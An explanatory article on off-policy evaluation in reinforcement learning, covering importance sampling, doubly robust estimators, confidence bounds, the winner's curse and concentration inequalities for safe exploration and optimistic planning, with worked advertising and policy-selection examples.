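# Point estimates and confidence bounds in off-policy evaluation: what safe exploration and optimistic planning need

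## What is off-policy evaluation, and what is a confidence bound?

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a rule for making decisions would perform, using only records of decisions made under other rules. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how to choose actions over time to collect as much reward as possible. The task arises when trying out the new rule would be expensive, risky, unethical or illegal (Jiang and Li, 2016, *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*). Common examples are medicine, education and online advertising.

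An evaluation may produce a single number, called a point estimate. It may also produce confidence bounds, which limit how far that number could be from the true value. These bounds matter most when someone has to act on the result. A lower bound helps someone who fears making things worse, and an upper bound helps someone looking for options worth trying.

### An advertiser with old logs

Suppose a website shows each visitor one of two adverts, A or B. The *state*, s, is what the system has on record about the visitor at that moment, namely the page, the device and the time of day. The *action*, a, is the advert it shows. The *reward*, r, is 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 otherwise. A *trajectory* is one recorded sequence of states, actions and rewards, and the *return*, G, is the total reward along it. Later rewards are often reduced by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which multiplies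 a reward once for every step of delay. In the simplest case the visitor sees one advert and leaves, so the trajectory has a single step and the return equals that step's reward.

A *policy*, π, gives the probability of each action in each state. Its *value* is the expected return when π makes all the choices:

J(π) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

For the advertiser, J(π) is the click rate over an unlimited number of visitors. The *Q-function*, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. With one advert per visitor, Q(s, a) is the click rate of advert a among visitors in state s.

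Until now the site has shown A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2 to every visitor. This is the *behaviour policy*, b, which produced the data. It is also called the "logging policy"; *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) uses both terms. Here it is also the *baseline policy*, the one now in use, against which any new policy is compared. Suppose somebody proposes reversing the probabilities, to 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B. This proposed policy, which the site has never run, is the *target policy*.

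The log holds ten records. Eight are showings of A, with two clicks, and two are showings of B, with one click. The raw click rate, 3 in 10, reflects the old policy. To estimate the new policy's click rate, we multiply each record's outcome by an *importance weight*, the probability of the logged action under the new (target) policy divided by its probability under the old (behaviour) policy.

| Advert | Behaviour policy | Target policy | Weight | Showings | Clicks | Weighted clicks |
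|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 8 | 2 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The weighted clicks add up to 4.5, and dividing by the ten records gives an estimate of 0.45, which makes the proposed policy look 50% better than the present one. If the one visitor who clicked on B had not clicked, the estimate would be 0.05, and the proposed policy would look far worse than the present one.

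Real advertising logs have longer trajectories but a much lower click rate. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) used a simulator trained on data from the website of a Fortune 50 company. Each trajectory had 20 steps, with two classes of advert to choose from at each step. When the two classes were chosen with equal probability, only about 0.38% of steps produced a click, so most trajectories had a return of zero.

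### Three kinds of point estimate

The calculation above is **importance sampling**. For n trajectories with returns Gᵢ and weights wᵢ, its general form is

estimate = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢGᵢ, where wᵢ = Πₜ π(aₜ|sₜ) / b(aₜ|sₜ)

so that a trajectory of many steps has a weight equal to the product of its single-step ratios. The reason it works is short. The behaviour policy produces an action with frequency b, the weight divides by b and multiplies by π, and what remains is the frequency under the target policy. The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over repeated datasets equals J(π), and *consistent*, meaning that it converges to J(π) as the log grows. Both properties need *overlap*: the logged data must contain the states and actions that the target policy would reach. Had the site never shown B, no weight on A's records could make up for it.

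Its weakness is high variance. Rare actions get large weights, so a few records can determine almost the whole estimate, and multiplying the weights together makes this worse with every step. If a visitor saw ten adverts in a row under the two policies above, the weights would range from about one millionth to about one million. Jiang and Li warn that the variance easily grows exponentially with the trajectory's length.

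*Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Precup, Sutton and Singh, 2000) reports an early experiment on 100 random decision problems, each with 100 states and two actions per state. The target policy picked the first action 80% of the time, and one of the two behaviour policies picked it 20% of the time, the same reversal as in the advert example. Over as many as 1,000 trajectories, plain importance sampling improved slowly and had high variance. *Weighted* importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n, did much better. When an unlikely action turns up, its large weight is also added to the denominator, which limits its effect on the estimate. This method has some bias in small samples but is still consistent.

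A second approach drops the weights altogether and **averages a fitted Q-function**. The analyst first fits a model Q̂ of the target policy's Q-function to the log, by regression, or else fits a model of the whole environment and computes Q̂ from that. The estimate then averages the model's predictions over the starting states, with the target policy's own probabilities:

estimate = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ π(a|sᵢ) Q̂(sᵢ, a)

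In the ten records, the click rates are 0.25 for A and 0.5 for B, which gives 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.45 again. The estimates agree because the log splits exactly 80 to 20 between A and B. If the log had by chance contained seven showings of A and three of B, with the same clicks, B's observed click rate would have been a third instead of a half. Plain importance sampling would still return 0.45, because it counts weighted clicks and ignores how often A and B were each shown. The fitted Q-function would return 0.32, and weighted importance sampling 0.33.

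The second approach is therefore steadier, but it risks bias. If the regression has no term for which advert the visitor saw, it predicts the overall click rate, 0.30, for both adverts, and the value estimate is also 0.30. More data of the same kind would not fix this, because the error comes from the form of the model. Jiang and Li consider such bias generally hard to quantify from data, so they do not trust regression-based estimates when the stakes are high.

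**Doubly robust** estimation combines the two. It starts from the model's prediction and uses importance weights only to correct the model's errors on the logged actions. For one-step trajectories:

estimate = (1/n) Σᵢ [ Σₐ π(a|sᵢ) Q̂(sᵢ, a) + wᵢ(rᵢ − Q̂(sᵢ, aᵢ)) ]

Suppose a crude model, fitted to an earlier batch, predicts 0.30 for either advert in the log with seven showings of A and three of B. The corrections add 0.0375, which raises the estimate to about 0.34, close to what a sensible model would have given. For longer trajectories, Jiang and Li apply the same formula at each step, working backwards from the last and adding the estimate for the remaining steps to the immediate reward. The method is called doubly robust because of cases where the behaviour policy's probabilities are also unknown. The analyst then fits both the probabilities and the reward model, and getting either one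 right is enough to remove the bias in large samples.

When the probabilities are known, the method is unbiased even if Q̂ is poor, provided the analyst fits Q̂ on separate data. A good Q̂ shrinks the errors that the weights multiply, which usually reduces the variance. But it removes only the variance that comes from the behaviour policy's choice of actions. Jiang and Li show that even a perfect Q̂ can leave a large variance when rewards or state transitions are random. For example, if B's click rate is 0.5 and Q̂ predicts exactly that, the outcome of each showing still differs from the prediction by 0.5, and a weight of 4 turns that into an error of 2.

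### What a confidence bound promises

A *confidence interval* for J(π) is a pair of numbers, L and U, that a procedure computes from the log. The analyst chooses a small error probability δ, and the procedure has *level* 1−δ if

P(L ≤ J(π) ≤ U) ≥ 1−δ

With δ = 0.05, this is the 95% interval. Often only one side matters. A *lower bound* at level 1−δ is a number L that exceeds the true value with probability at most δ, and an *upper bound* is a number U that falls below it with probability at most δ. A lower and an upper bound, each with error probability δ/2, together form an interval at level 1−δ. The procedure of Thomas and colleagues takes a confidence level and returns a lower bound. Given a threshold instead, such as today's click rate, it returns the confidence that the new policy's value is at least that high. The formulas depend mainly on the number of trajectories and the size of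 the weights.

The probability in these definitions comes from the randomness in the data. Suppose the advertiser could collect the log a thousand times, with the same kind of visitors and the same behaviour policy, and compute a 95% interval each time. J(π) would be the same each time but the intervals would vary, and about 950 or more of them should contain it. The proportion that do is the *coverage rate*. A procedure with a stated level of 95% may in practice have a coverage rate of 99%, which makes it conservative, or of 80%, which means its intervals miss J(π) more often than stated.

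The 95% confidence level describes the procedure that produces the interval. J(π) is a fixed number, so a single finished interval, say 0.10 to 0.70, either contains it or does not, and the 95% is not the probability that it does. Assigning a probability to J(π) itself requires a prior belief about its value, and the resulting Bayesian range is called a credible interval. The 95% is also not the probability that the next log's estimate will land in the same range.

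A useful procedure keeps its stated coverage level and produces intervals with a small *width*, U − L. A click rate always lies between 0 and 1, so the interval from 0 to 1 has a coverage rate of 100%, but it is useless because it excludes no possible value.

These estimates and bounds concern the average outcome, not how much individual outcomes vary. With ten million records instead of ten, the advertiser's interval might narrow around 0.45, but each visitor would still produce a 0 or a 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.5. Uncertainty that more data can reduce is called *epistemic*, and the inherent spread that remains is called *aleatoric*. Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020) argue in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning* that most model-based algorithms distinguish the two when learning a model but ignore the distinction when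 choosing a policy, and so explore too little. Confusing the two can also mislead a doctor, because a treatment policy with a high lower bound on its average outcome may still go badly for some patients.

### Safe exploration and optimistic planning

*Safe exploration* means trying new behaviour while limiting the chance or amount of harm during learning. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, require safety throughout learning, not only once it has finished. Their example is a Mars rover on unfamiliar ground, where a single mistake can do damage. In the theoretical work that *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) reviews, the limit may apply to something separate from reward or to reward itself, as when the agent must always earn more than some baseline. The advertiser's problem has a limit of the second kind, on reward itself.

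*Optimistic planning* means planning as if the most favourable possibility consistent with the data were true. *A Unifying View of Optimism in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Neu and Pike-Burke, 2020) describes the usual method, which is to keep a set of statistically plausible models of the world, find the policy and model that together give the highest value, and run that policy. Researchers judge such methods by their *regret*, the value lost by running the chosen policies instead of always running the best one.

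Wang, Gao and Zha (2020) write in *Reliable Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that the lower bound of a confidence interval lets a decision-maker explore policies with a safety guarantee, while the upper bound serves algorithms that have to balance exploring against exploiting what they already know. Choosing the policy with the highest lower bound is called *pessimism*, and choosing the one with the highest upper bound is called *optimism*.

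### A short history

Importance sampling was already a classical technique in statistics when Precup and colleagues brought it to off-policy evaluation in 2000. They wanted to learn about many policies from one stream of experience. They compared estimators by mean squared error and did not give bounds for individual estimates.

In 2015, Thomas and colleagues observed that existing methods for sequential problems gave no confidence statements, and provided a lower bound based on importance sampling. Thomas's dissertation from the same year, *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, presented "high confidence off-policy evaluation" as a new problem. In 2016, Jiang and Li extended the doubly robust estimator from one-step to many-step problems and suggested using it instead of importance sampling in such bounds.

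These early bounds inherited the products of weights, which can grow so large over long trajectories that the bounds became too wide to use. From 2020, several groups looked for intervals that avoid these products. *CoinDICE* (Dai, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) computes intervals without per-step ratios, from a fixed dataset whose behaviour policies may be unknown. Wang and colleagues reweighted states by how often each policy visits them, and took the worst and best cases over a set of plausible environments as their lower and upper bounds. By the time of Shi's survey, *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the methods could be classified by their type of point estimate and by the statistical technique used to turn it into an interval.

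## Why is an accurate point estimate not enough to act on?

An evaluation method can be accurate on average and still badly wrong on the one dataset a decision-maker has. In 2020 Wang and colleagues observed that most research on off-policy evaluation had aimed at accurate point estimates. They argued that it is "equally important to quantify the uncertainty" around them, because safe exploration needs the lower bound and optimistic planning needs the upper bound.

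Thomas and colleagues made the cautious half of this argument in 2015, writing that "estimates of performance without associated confidences are not sufficient" because off-policy methods have high variance. Wang and colleagues later added the optimistic half, and claimed that the same data should yield one number for cautious decisions and a different one for optimistic decisions.

Point estimates still get most of the attention, as *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits* (2025) remarks in its review of the field.

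### Two policies, three ways to choose

Suppose an organisation knows from years of use that its baseline policy has a value of 0.55. Analysts use the baseline's logs to evaluate two new policies. Policy A resembles the baseline, so the logs hold many relevant records. Policy B often takes actions that the baseline rarely took, so its estimate depends on a few records with large weights. The *standard error* is the typical size of an estimate's error over repeated datasets. If the errors are roughly normal, a one-sided 95% bound lies 1.645 standard errors from the estimate.

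| Policy | Point estimate | Standard error | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.567 | 0.633 |
| B | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.393 | 0.887 |

Anyone who goes by the point estimate will choose B, while a cautious person will choose A because it is the only policy whose lower bound is above 0.55. If B were worth exactly as much as the baseline, estimation error alone would produce an estimate of 0.64 or more in about 27% of datasets. If A were worth exactly as much as the baseline, error alone would produce an estimate at least as high as A's in 0.6% of datasets.

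A manager who believes the 0.64 estimate will give B to everybody and consider the matter settled. An explorer will also choose B, but because its value is uncertain and could be as high as 0.887. That uncertainty is a reason to run B on a limited number of cases, watch the results, and drop it if they disappoint.

The rules' choices differ only because the intervals have different widths. If B's standard error were also 0.02, its bounds would be 0.607 and 0.673, and all three rules would select B.

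*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes interval estimates as a natural "deployment gate", because a narrow interval centred above the behaviour policy's value suggests that deployment is safe, while a wide one suggests that the data cannot support confident claims. Policy A would pass this gate and policy B would not. But failing would not be evidence that B is a bad policy, and an organisation that discards every policy with a wide interval will never find out which of them were good.

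### The best-looking of a hundred policies

Policies A and B were chosen in advance. More often, developers generate many candidates, evaluate them all and choose the one with the highest estimate. Choosing this way creates a new error, even when each policy's estimate is unbiased.

Take 100 policies, each worth exactly 0.50, with independent normal errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of 100 such errors averages about 2.5 standard deviations, so

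E[highest estimate] ≈ 0.50 + 2.5 × 0.1 = 0.75

The winner is worth no more than the others, so its apparent advantage is entirely luck. Its estimate would average about 0.58 with three candidates and about 0.70 with 30. The figure for 30 is in line with the rule of thumb in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* that the disappointment at 30 options is around twice the standard deviation of the estimates. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the "optimizer's curse" in their paper of that title, and it is also called the "winner's curse".

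How much harm this overestimate does depends on the decision. *Valuing Winners* (2026) separates picking the right option from predicting how well the chosen option will do. When the 100 policies are equally good, no choice among them is wrong, so only the prediction is affected. But if the alternative is the baseline, worth 0.55, the winner appears to be 0.20 better, and switching to it loses 0.05.

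The figure of 0.75 assumes independent errors and equal true values, and both assumptions make the effect larger. Estimates from a single log share many of the same records, so their errors tend to be correlated. If each pair of errors had a correlation of 0.75, the average inflation would halve, to about 0.125. Real policies also differ in quality, which makes the better ones more likely to receive the highest estimates. In Smith and Winkler's simulations, the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart. They corrected the simulated figures in 2007, but this pattern remained.

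Off-policy estimates differ greatly in precision from one policy to another. Suppose the estimates for 50 of the policies have errors with a standard deviation of 0.02, like A's, and the estimates for the other 50 have errors with a standard deviation of 0.15, like B's. Every policy still has a true value of 0.50. On average, the highest estimate will be about 0.54 in the precise group and about 0.84 in the noisy group. Ranking by point estimate therefore favours the policies that the log has least information about, which are usually those that differ most from current practice.

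An ordinary lower bound does not solve this by itself. In the original example, subtracting 1.645 standard errors from the winner's 0.75 leaves about 0.59, which is still above both the true value and the baseline. The bound fails here because its 95% guarantee applies to a policy chosen before anyone looked at the estimates. To make all 100 lower bounds hold simultaneously with 95% probability, the analyst can divide the permitted error of 5% by 100. Each bound then lies about 3.3 standard errors below its estimate, and the winner's falls to 0.42. Alternatively, the analyst can hold back some data and use it to evaluate only the winner.

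The same thing happens when an algorithm searches a whole class of policies without a written list of candidates. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) examines the choice of which k people or units should receive a treatment. When the algorithm learns its choice from the data used for evaluation, a plain doubly robust estimate overstates the result. Fitting only the reward model on separate data does not fix this, because the algorithm has selected units whose outcomes happened to be high, and that luck remains in the correction term.

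Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show how large the error can get in a realistic problem. Refugee matching assigns refugees to cities with limited places, aiming to raise employment. The researchers built a synthetic dataset that closely resembles the one in an earlier published study, except that no assignment policy can do better than random assignment. When they applied that study's algorithm and evaluation method, the estimated gain was around 60%, although the true gain was zero. Published estimates for real refugee matching range from 22% to 75%.

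The evaluation method averaged a fitted model's predictions, as is usual in the field. Bastani and colleagues found that 53 of 55 papers on data-driven decisions published in *Management Science* over the past decade relied on this method. Some of those papers defended the practice by splitting the data, so that one model is used to choose the policy and a second, fitted to other records, to evaluate it. Splitting removes the advantage a policy gains from random noise in the data used to choose it, but not any systematic error that the two models share. For example, flexible models pull their predictions towards zero where data are scarce, which stops them from fitting noise. If this makes one city look too good for a certain group of refugees, the policy chosen with the first model will send them there, and the second model will also overestimate the benefit.

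The false gains were also stable. Refitting the model on many resampled datasets, a technique called bootstrapping, again produced substantial improvements. An interval based on how much the estimates vary between resamples would have been narrow and wrong. Real refugee matching does bring benefits, however. After the critique, the group behind the earlier study produced new estimates that do not depend on a fitted model, and these establish gains.

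Bastani and colleagues regard importance weighting on held-out data from a randomised trial as the gold standard. It supports valid confidence intervals but can have very high variance, so the intervals can be wide, reflecting uncertainty that the fitted model's estimate did not show. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that methods that only correct the estimate of a poor policy do not produce a better one. Its own method accounts for precision during the search by trading off a policy's expected value against its expected z-score, which is the estimated improvement over the existing policy divided by the standard error. In the two-policy example, A has a z-score of 2.5 and B has 0.6.

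### Equal accuracy, unequal risk

Finding the most accurate estimator and trusting it may not avoid these problems. In *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation*, Kiyohara, Kishimoto and colleagues (2023) argue that the usual measures of accuracy leave out part of what matters once policies reach real users.

Policies are commonly selected in two stages. An estimator ranks the candidates from logged data, and then an online A/B test runs the top k on real users. The best performer in the test becomes the new production policy. A harmful policy among the top k will probably lose the test, but it does damage while the test is running.

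Researchers usually score estimators in one of three ways. Mean squared error measures how far the estimates are from the true values. Rank correlation measures how well the estimates reproduce the true order of the policies. Regret, as used here, is the gap between the best policy available and the one with the highest estimate. Kiyohara and colleagues propose a fourth score, adapted from a measure of investment performance:

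SharpeRatio@k = (best@k − J(b)) / std@k

Here best@k is the true value of the best policy on the shortlist, J(b) is the value of the behaviour policy, and std@k is the standard deviation of the true values on the shortlist. Suppose the behaviour policy has a value of 10. A shortlist with true values of 12, 11 and 10 scores 2.45. A shortlist with values of 12, 4 and 3 has an equally good best policy but scores only 0.50, because the test would expose users to two very poor policies.

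In the first of two constructed scenarios, estimator X underestimates some near-optimal policies and estimator Y overestimates some bad ones. Both have a mean squared error of 11.3, a rank correlation of 0.413 and zero regret, but Y's three-policy shortlist contains worse policies than X's. The best policy on each list is equally good, so X gets a higher SharpeRatio@k because its shortlist has lower risk, which is the metric's denominator.

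The second scenario compares estimator W, which consistently underestimates, with estimator Z, which ranks policies at random. Their conventional scores are again nearly the same. Under SharpeRatio@k, the better estimator depends on the value of the behaviour policy, which is the policy already in use. When the behaviour policy is worth 5, W scores higher because its shortlist is less risky. At 10, the two score about the same. At 15, few candidates improve on the behaviour policy, and Z scores higher because its shortlist is more likely to include one that does. Accuracy scores don't reflect this difference because they are calculated without the behaviour policy's value.

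The researchers then compared five estimators on seven simulated control tasks, with ten random repetitions of each. The best estimator by SharpeRatio@5 differed from the best by rank correlation in 36 of the 70 trials, from the best by mean squared error in 42 and from the best by regret in 59. In MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to climb a hill, an estimator that weights states and actions by how often each policy reaches them did well on both mean squared error and regret, but it was a worst-case choice once the shortlist held more than three policies.

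Disagreement between two scores does not prove that the new one is better, and SharpeRatio@k treats all spread as risk, even spread caused by an unusually good policy. If the 12 in the first shortlist above were 20, the true values would be 20, 11 and 10. The shortlist would be at least as good in every position, but its score would fall from 2.45 to 2.22.

The score also requires the true values, so it can rank estimators in a simulator, but an advertiser cannot use it to check whether a particular policy is safe. The results support the claim that similarly accurate estimators can carry very different risks in deployment. Because all the estimators in the benchmark produced point estimates, it did not test whether confidence bounds would have reduced those risks.

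### Policies that looked safe

In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) directly compare point estimates with bounds. Their setting is safe offline reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns a policy from a fixed dataset and must keep the policy's expected *cost* within a budget. Cost measures harm and is separate from reward. Because high cost is bad, an upper bound is the cautious choice for cost, just as a lower bound is for reward.

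Their method selects trajectories that appear safe and trains a policy to imitate them. They trained five policies on each of 15 simulated tasks, using different random starting points, or seeds. The method's average cost was within the budget on 12 tasks. The researchers then ran each finished policy for 2,000 new episodes and computed a 90% upper bound on its expected cost. They certified a task only if the bounds for all five policies were within the budget, which was true of 10 tasks.

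The two that had looked safe but failed to certify were CarButton2 and PointCircle1. PointGoal2, which did certify, makes a useful comparison.

| Task | Budget | Average cost | Highest upper bound among the five policies | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal2 | 25 | 18.47 | 24.0 | yes |
| CarButton2 | 25 | 18.40 | 26.1 | no |
| PointCircle1 | 25 | 20.96 | 65.8 | no |

CarButton2 had a slightly lower average cost than PointGoal2 and still failed by 1.1. All five of its policies had an average cost within the budget. Most likely, the policies are safe and CarButton2 failed because the bound makes no assumptions about the shape of the cost distribution and is therefore conservative.

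In PointCircle1, by contrast, part of the problem was that a single number summarised five different policies. Three of them had average costs between 4.7 and 7.3, while the other two had 27.6 and 59.1. The average over all five was within the budget, but an operator who deployed one of the two bad policies would have exceeded it. The bound showed this problem, but checking the five averages separately would have shown it too.

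Haroon and Fleming obtained these certificates by running the policies, so this was not off-policy evaluation. They acknowledge that an offline setting may not permit such trials. Even with direct trials, they needed a lot of data, because an episode's cost could in principle be as high as 1,000 and the bound has to allow for rare disasters that have not yet occurred. With 100 episodes, the standard formula would add about 70 to the average cost for this reason alone, so even 100 harmless episodes could not certify a budget of 25. With 2,000 episodes, it would add about 3.5. An off-policy bound also has to account for importance weights, so comparable certificates from logs alone would generally take even more data.

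### Does a risk-neutral decision-maker need bounds?

A serious objection to this comes from decision theory. A *risk-neutral* person cares only about the average outcome, so they value a guaranteed 0.60 as much as an even chance of 0.40 or 0.80. It seems they should choose the option with the highest expected value and ignore the uncertainty around it.

Health economists have argued for this position. Claxton, Neumann and colleagues (2001), in *Bayesian Value-of-Information Analysis*, hold that expected utility should decide the choice of treatment, and that the only valid reason to describe the uncertainty is to work out what further information would be worth. Vickers, Van Claster and colleagues (2023), in *Decision curve analysis*, give the example of a statistician who has to catch a train. One bus gets to the station on time in 70% of cases and the other in 67%, and the difference is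 far from statistically significant. Since the statistician has to take one of them, it makes sense to take the first.

In a medical example from Vickers and colleagues, a model predicts which men have high-grade prostate cancer. In a study of 600 patients, it would spare 9 in every 100 an unpleasant biopsy, after allowing for missed cancers. But the confidence interval includes the possibility that the model does worse than giving everyone a biopsy. Excluding that possibility at the usual decision threshold would require a study four or five times larger. At a stricter threshold, even 250,000 patients would probably be too few. They argue that patients would on the whole be worse off if hospitals waited for statistical significance.

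A good argument against requiring every new policy's 95% lower bound to exceed the baseline is that this rule can reject policies that are probably better. For example, a policy with an estimate of 0.60 and a standard error of 0.04 has a lower bound of 0.534, so it would fail against the baseline of 0.55. The person who sets δ decides how much risk of rejecting a better policy to accept.

Expected value is all anyone needs under two conditions. The choice must be final, with nothing to learn from it. The numbers being compared must also be *posterior means*, where a posterior mean is the average of a policy's possible values given the data and everything known beforehand. If B's posterior mean is 0.64 and A's is 0.60, a risk-neutral person should choose B. Choosing A for its higher lower bound would give up 0.04 on average.

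An off-policy point estimate is generally not a posterior mean, and the standard error is needed to turn it into one. Suppose experience suggests that new policies are on average as good as the baseline, with true values spread around 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Under normal distributions, the posterior mean moves from 0.55 towards the estimate by the fraction

0.05² / (0.05² + standard error²)

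The fraction is 0.86 for A, which gives a posterior mean of 0.593, and only 0.10 for B, which gives 0.559. The ranking reverses because B's estimate is weak evidence, not because of any aversion to risk. Smith and Winkler proposed the same remedy for the optimizer's curse, adjusting each estimate for its precision and ranking the options by the results. If the prior belief is right, the winner's posterior mean is not inflated, however many candidates there were.

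The ranking then depends on the prior. B ranks higher again if the true values of new policies have a standard deviation above about 0.165, which would mean that new policies are often far better or far worse than the baseline. An organisation can check this assumption if it has a record of many past trials, but not if it is considering its first radical change. A frequentist bound has the advantage of needing no prior.

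Expected value can also mislead when losses matter more than gains. Suppose a clinic weights any shortfall from the baseline three times as heavily as an equal gain. Even if the original estimates and standard errors correctly describe its beliefs, A now scores 0.050 and B scores 0.039. The clinic is still maximising an expectation, but of a curved function of the policy's value, so the result depends on the whole spread. In decision theory this curvature is risk aversion, so a strict defender of the objection could reply that the clinic is no longer risk-neutral.

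Glynn and Lomas (2023), in *How Uncertainty Matters Under Risk Neutrality*, answer that reply with cases in which the decision-maker has no aversion to risk. A health service with a fixed budget may find that each additional overspend displaces more valuable care than the one before. A treatment with uncertain costs then does more harm on average than one with the same expected cost and no uncertainty. They call the resulting caution "apparent" risk aversion. They also consider treatments with unrecoverable costs, such as an investment in equipment. It may be best to restrict such a treatment to research until more evidence arrives, even if it looks better on average.

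Claxton and Vickers both accept the chance to learn as a reason to care about uncertainty. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* defines the value of new information as the expected net benefit with it minus the expected net benefit without it. Suppose that A is worth exactly 0.60 and that beliefs about B are centred on 0.64 with a standard deviation of 0.15. Adopting B immediately has an expected value of 0.64. If a short trial could reveal B's true value, the organisation could then choose the better option, which raises the expected value to about 0.682. The trial is therefore worth up to 0.042 for each later case. If the standard deviation were 0.02, the same trial would be worth about 0.0002 per case.

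## How is a confidence bound computed from logged trajectories?

The two-policy example used given standard errors and normally distributed errors. An analyst with a real log has to estimate the uncertainty from the log itself, and the errors may be far from normal.

Most methods begin by turning each trajectory into one number, the *importance-weighted return*:

Xᵢ = wᵢGᵢ

It helps to rescale the returns first, so that the worst possible return is 0 and the best is 1. Each Xᵢ is an unbiased estimate of J(π), so the log gives n independent numbers with mean J(π), and the task is to bound that mean.

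The difficulty is the distribution of these weighted returns. They are never negative, because neither the weights nor the returns are. Most are close to zero, because most trajectories contain actions that the target policy would seldom take, but a few are very large. In an example from Thomas and colleagues, with 100,000 trajectories of 20 steps each from a simplified mountain-car task, the average weighted return was 0.191 and the largest was about 316. The largest possible was over a billion, because each weight is a product of 20 ratios.

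### Three standard inequalities

A *concentration inequality* limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true mean. The simplest is Hoeffding's. If no Xᵢ can exceed b, then with probability at least 1−δ the true mean is no lower than

X̄ − b √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

where X̄ is the sample average. The margin depends only on b, n and δ. It would be the same if every trajectory in the log had an identical weighted return.

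The empirical Bernstein inequality also uses the sample variance, s²:

X̄ − 7b ln(2/δ) / (3(n−1)) − √( 2s² ln(2/δ) / n )

The last term resembles an ordinary margin of error. For δ = 0.05 it equals about 2.7 standard errors, compared with 1.645 under the normal approximation. The range b still appears in the middle term, but divided by n instead of √n, so its effect shrinks much faster as the log grows.

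When the weights are moderate, both inequalities work reasonably well. In the advertiser's log, the largest possible weighted click is 4, and ten records are too few for either inequality to give a lower bound above zero. If the log grew in the same proportions, the Hoeffding lower bound would exceed the current click rate of 0.30 after about 1,070 visitors, and the empirical Bernstein lower bound would exceed it after about 860.

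A few extreme weights widen this gap. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial that gives a new treatment to most patients with probability 1/5, but to a small high-risk group with probability 1/1000. To estimate the effect of treating everyone, the analyst gives most treated patients a weight of 5 and the few treated high-risk patients a weight of 1,000. Hoeffding's margin is then 200 times what it would be without the high-risk group, however small that group is. The variance also grows, but in proportion to how often the large weights occur. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) likewise distinguishes *Hoeffding-type* bounds, which depend on the largest weight, from *Bernstein-type* bounds, which depend on the average squared weight.

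Anderson's inequality, from 1969, relies on the proportion of a sample below any given value probably being close to the true proportion, and does not use b. With 100,000 trajectories and δ = 0.05, the two proportions differ by at most about 0.4 percentage points at every value simultaneously. The bound is the lowest mean compatible with this, which is the sample average after replacing the largest 0.4% of weighted returns with zeros. Because the argument concerns a single distribution, all the trajectories must come from one behaviour policy. The other two inequalities need only independence, so they can also handle a log produced by several policies.

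### Capping the largest returns

Thomas and colleagues wanted a bound with the precision of empirical Bernstein that did not depend on b. They capped each weighted return at a threshold c:

Yᵢ = min(Xᵢ, c)

Capping never raises a number, so the mean of Y is at most J(π). Any valid lower bound on the mean of Y is therefore also a valid lower bound on J(π). Y cannot exceed c, which the analyst chooses, so c can replace b.

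The proof takes a few lines. Dividing each Yᵢ by c gives a number between 0 and 1, and subtracting that from 1 gives another. The empirical Bernstein inequality puts an upper limit on the mean of these reversed numbers. Reversing them again turns the upper limit into a lower limit on the mean of Y/c, and multiplying by c gives the truncated bound:

Ȳ − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n−1)) − √( 2s² ln(2/δ) / n )

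where Ȳ and s² are now the average and variance of the capped returns.

Suppose the capped returns average 0.60, with a standard deviation of 1.5 and a cap of 10. For δ = 0.05 the formula gives:

| Trajectories | Range term | Variance term | Truncated bound | Hoeffding, same capped returns | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.086 | 0.129 | 0.385 | 0.213 | 0.522 |
| 10,000 | 0.009 | 0.041 | 0.551 | 0.478 | 0.575 |

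With ten times as much data, the range term falls by a factor of ten and the variance term by a factor of about three. If the baseline policy has a value of 0.55, as in the earlier example, the truncated bound exceeds it after about 9,800 trajectories, and the normal approximation would exceed it after about 2,400. A guarantee that holds for any distribution therefore requires about four times as much data here.

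On the mountain-car data, the 95% lower bounds were:

| Method | Lower bound | What the margin depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated bound | 0.154 | cap and variance of the capped returns |
| Anderson | 0.055 | the observed distribution |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 | largest possible return and variance |
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 | largest possible return |

The value of a policy cannot be below zero, so the last two bounds carry no information. Anderson's bound is informative but low. It replaces the top 0.4% of the weighted returns with zeros, which reduces the average from 0.191 to 0.055, so about 400 of the 100,000 trajectories supplied about 70% of the estimate. The truncated bound keeps part of those trajectories' contribution. Thomas and colleagues also found it the tightest of the four in their advertising simulator.

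A high cap c increases the range term, but a low one removes too much of the average. The best cap for the mountain-car data was around 100, which makes the range term about 0.009. Any cap the analyst fixed in advance would have given a valid bound, though many would have given a worse one.

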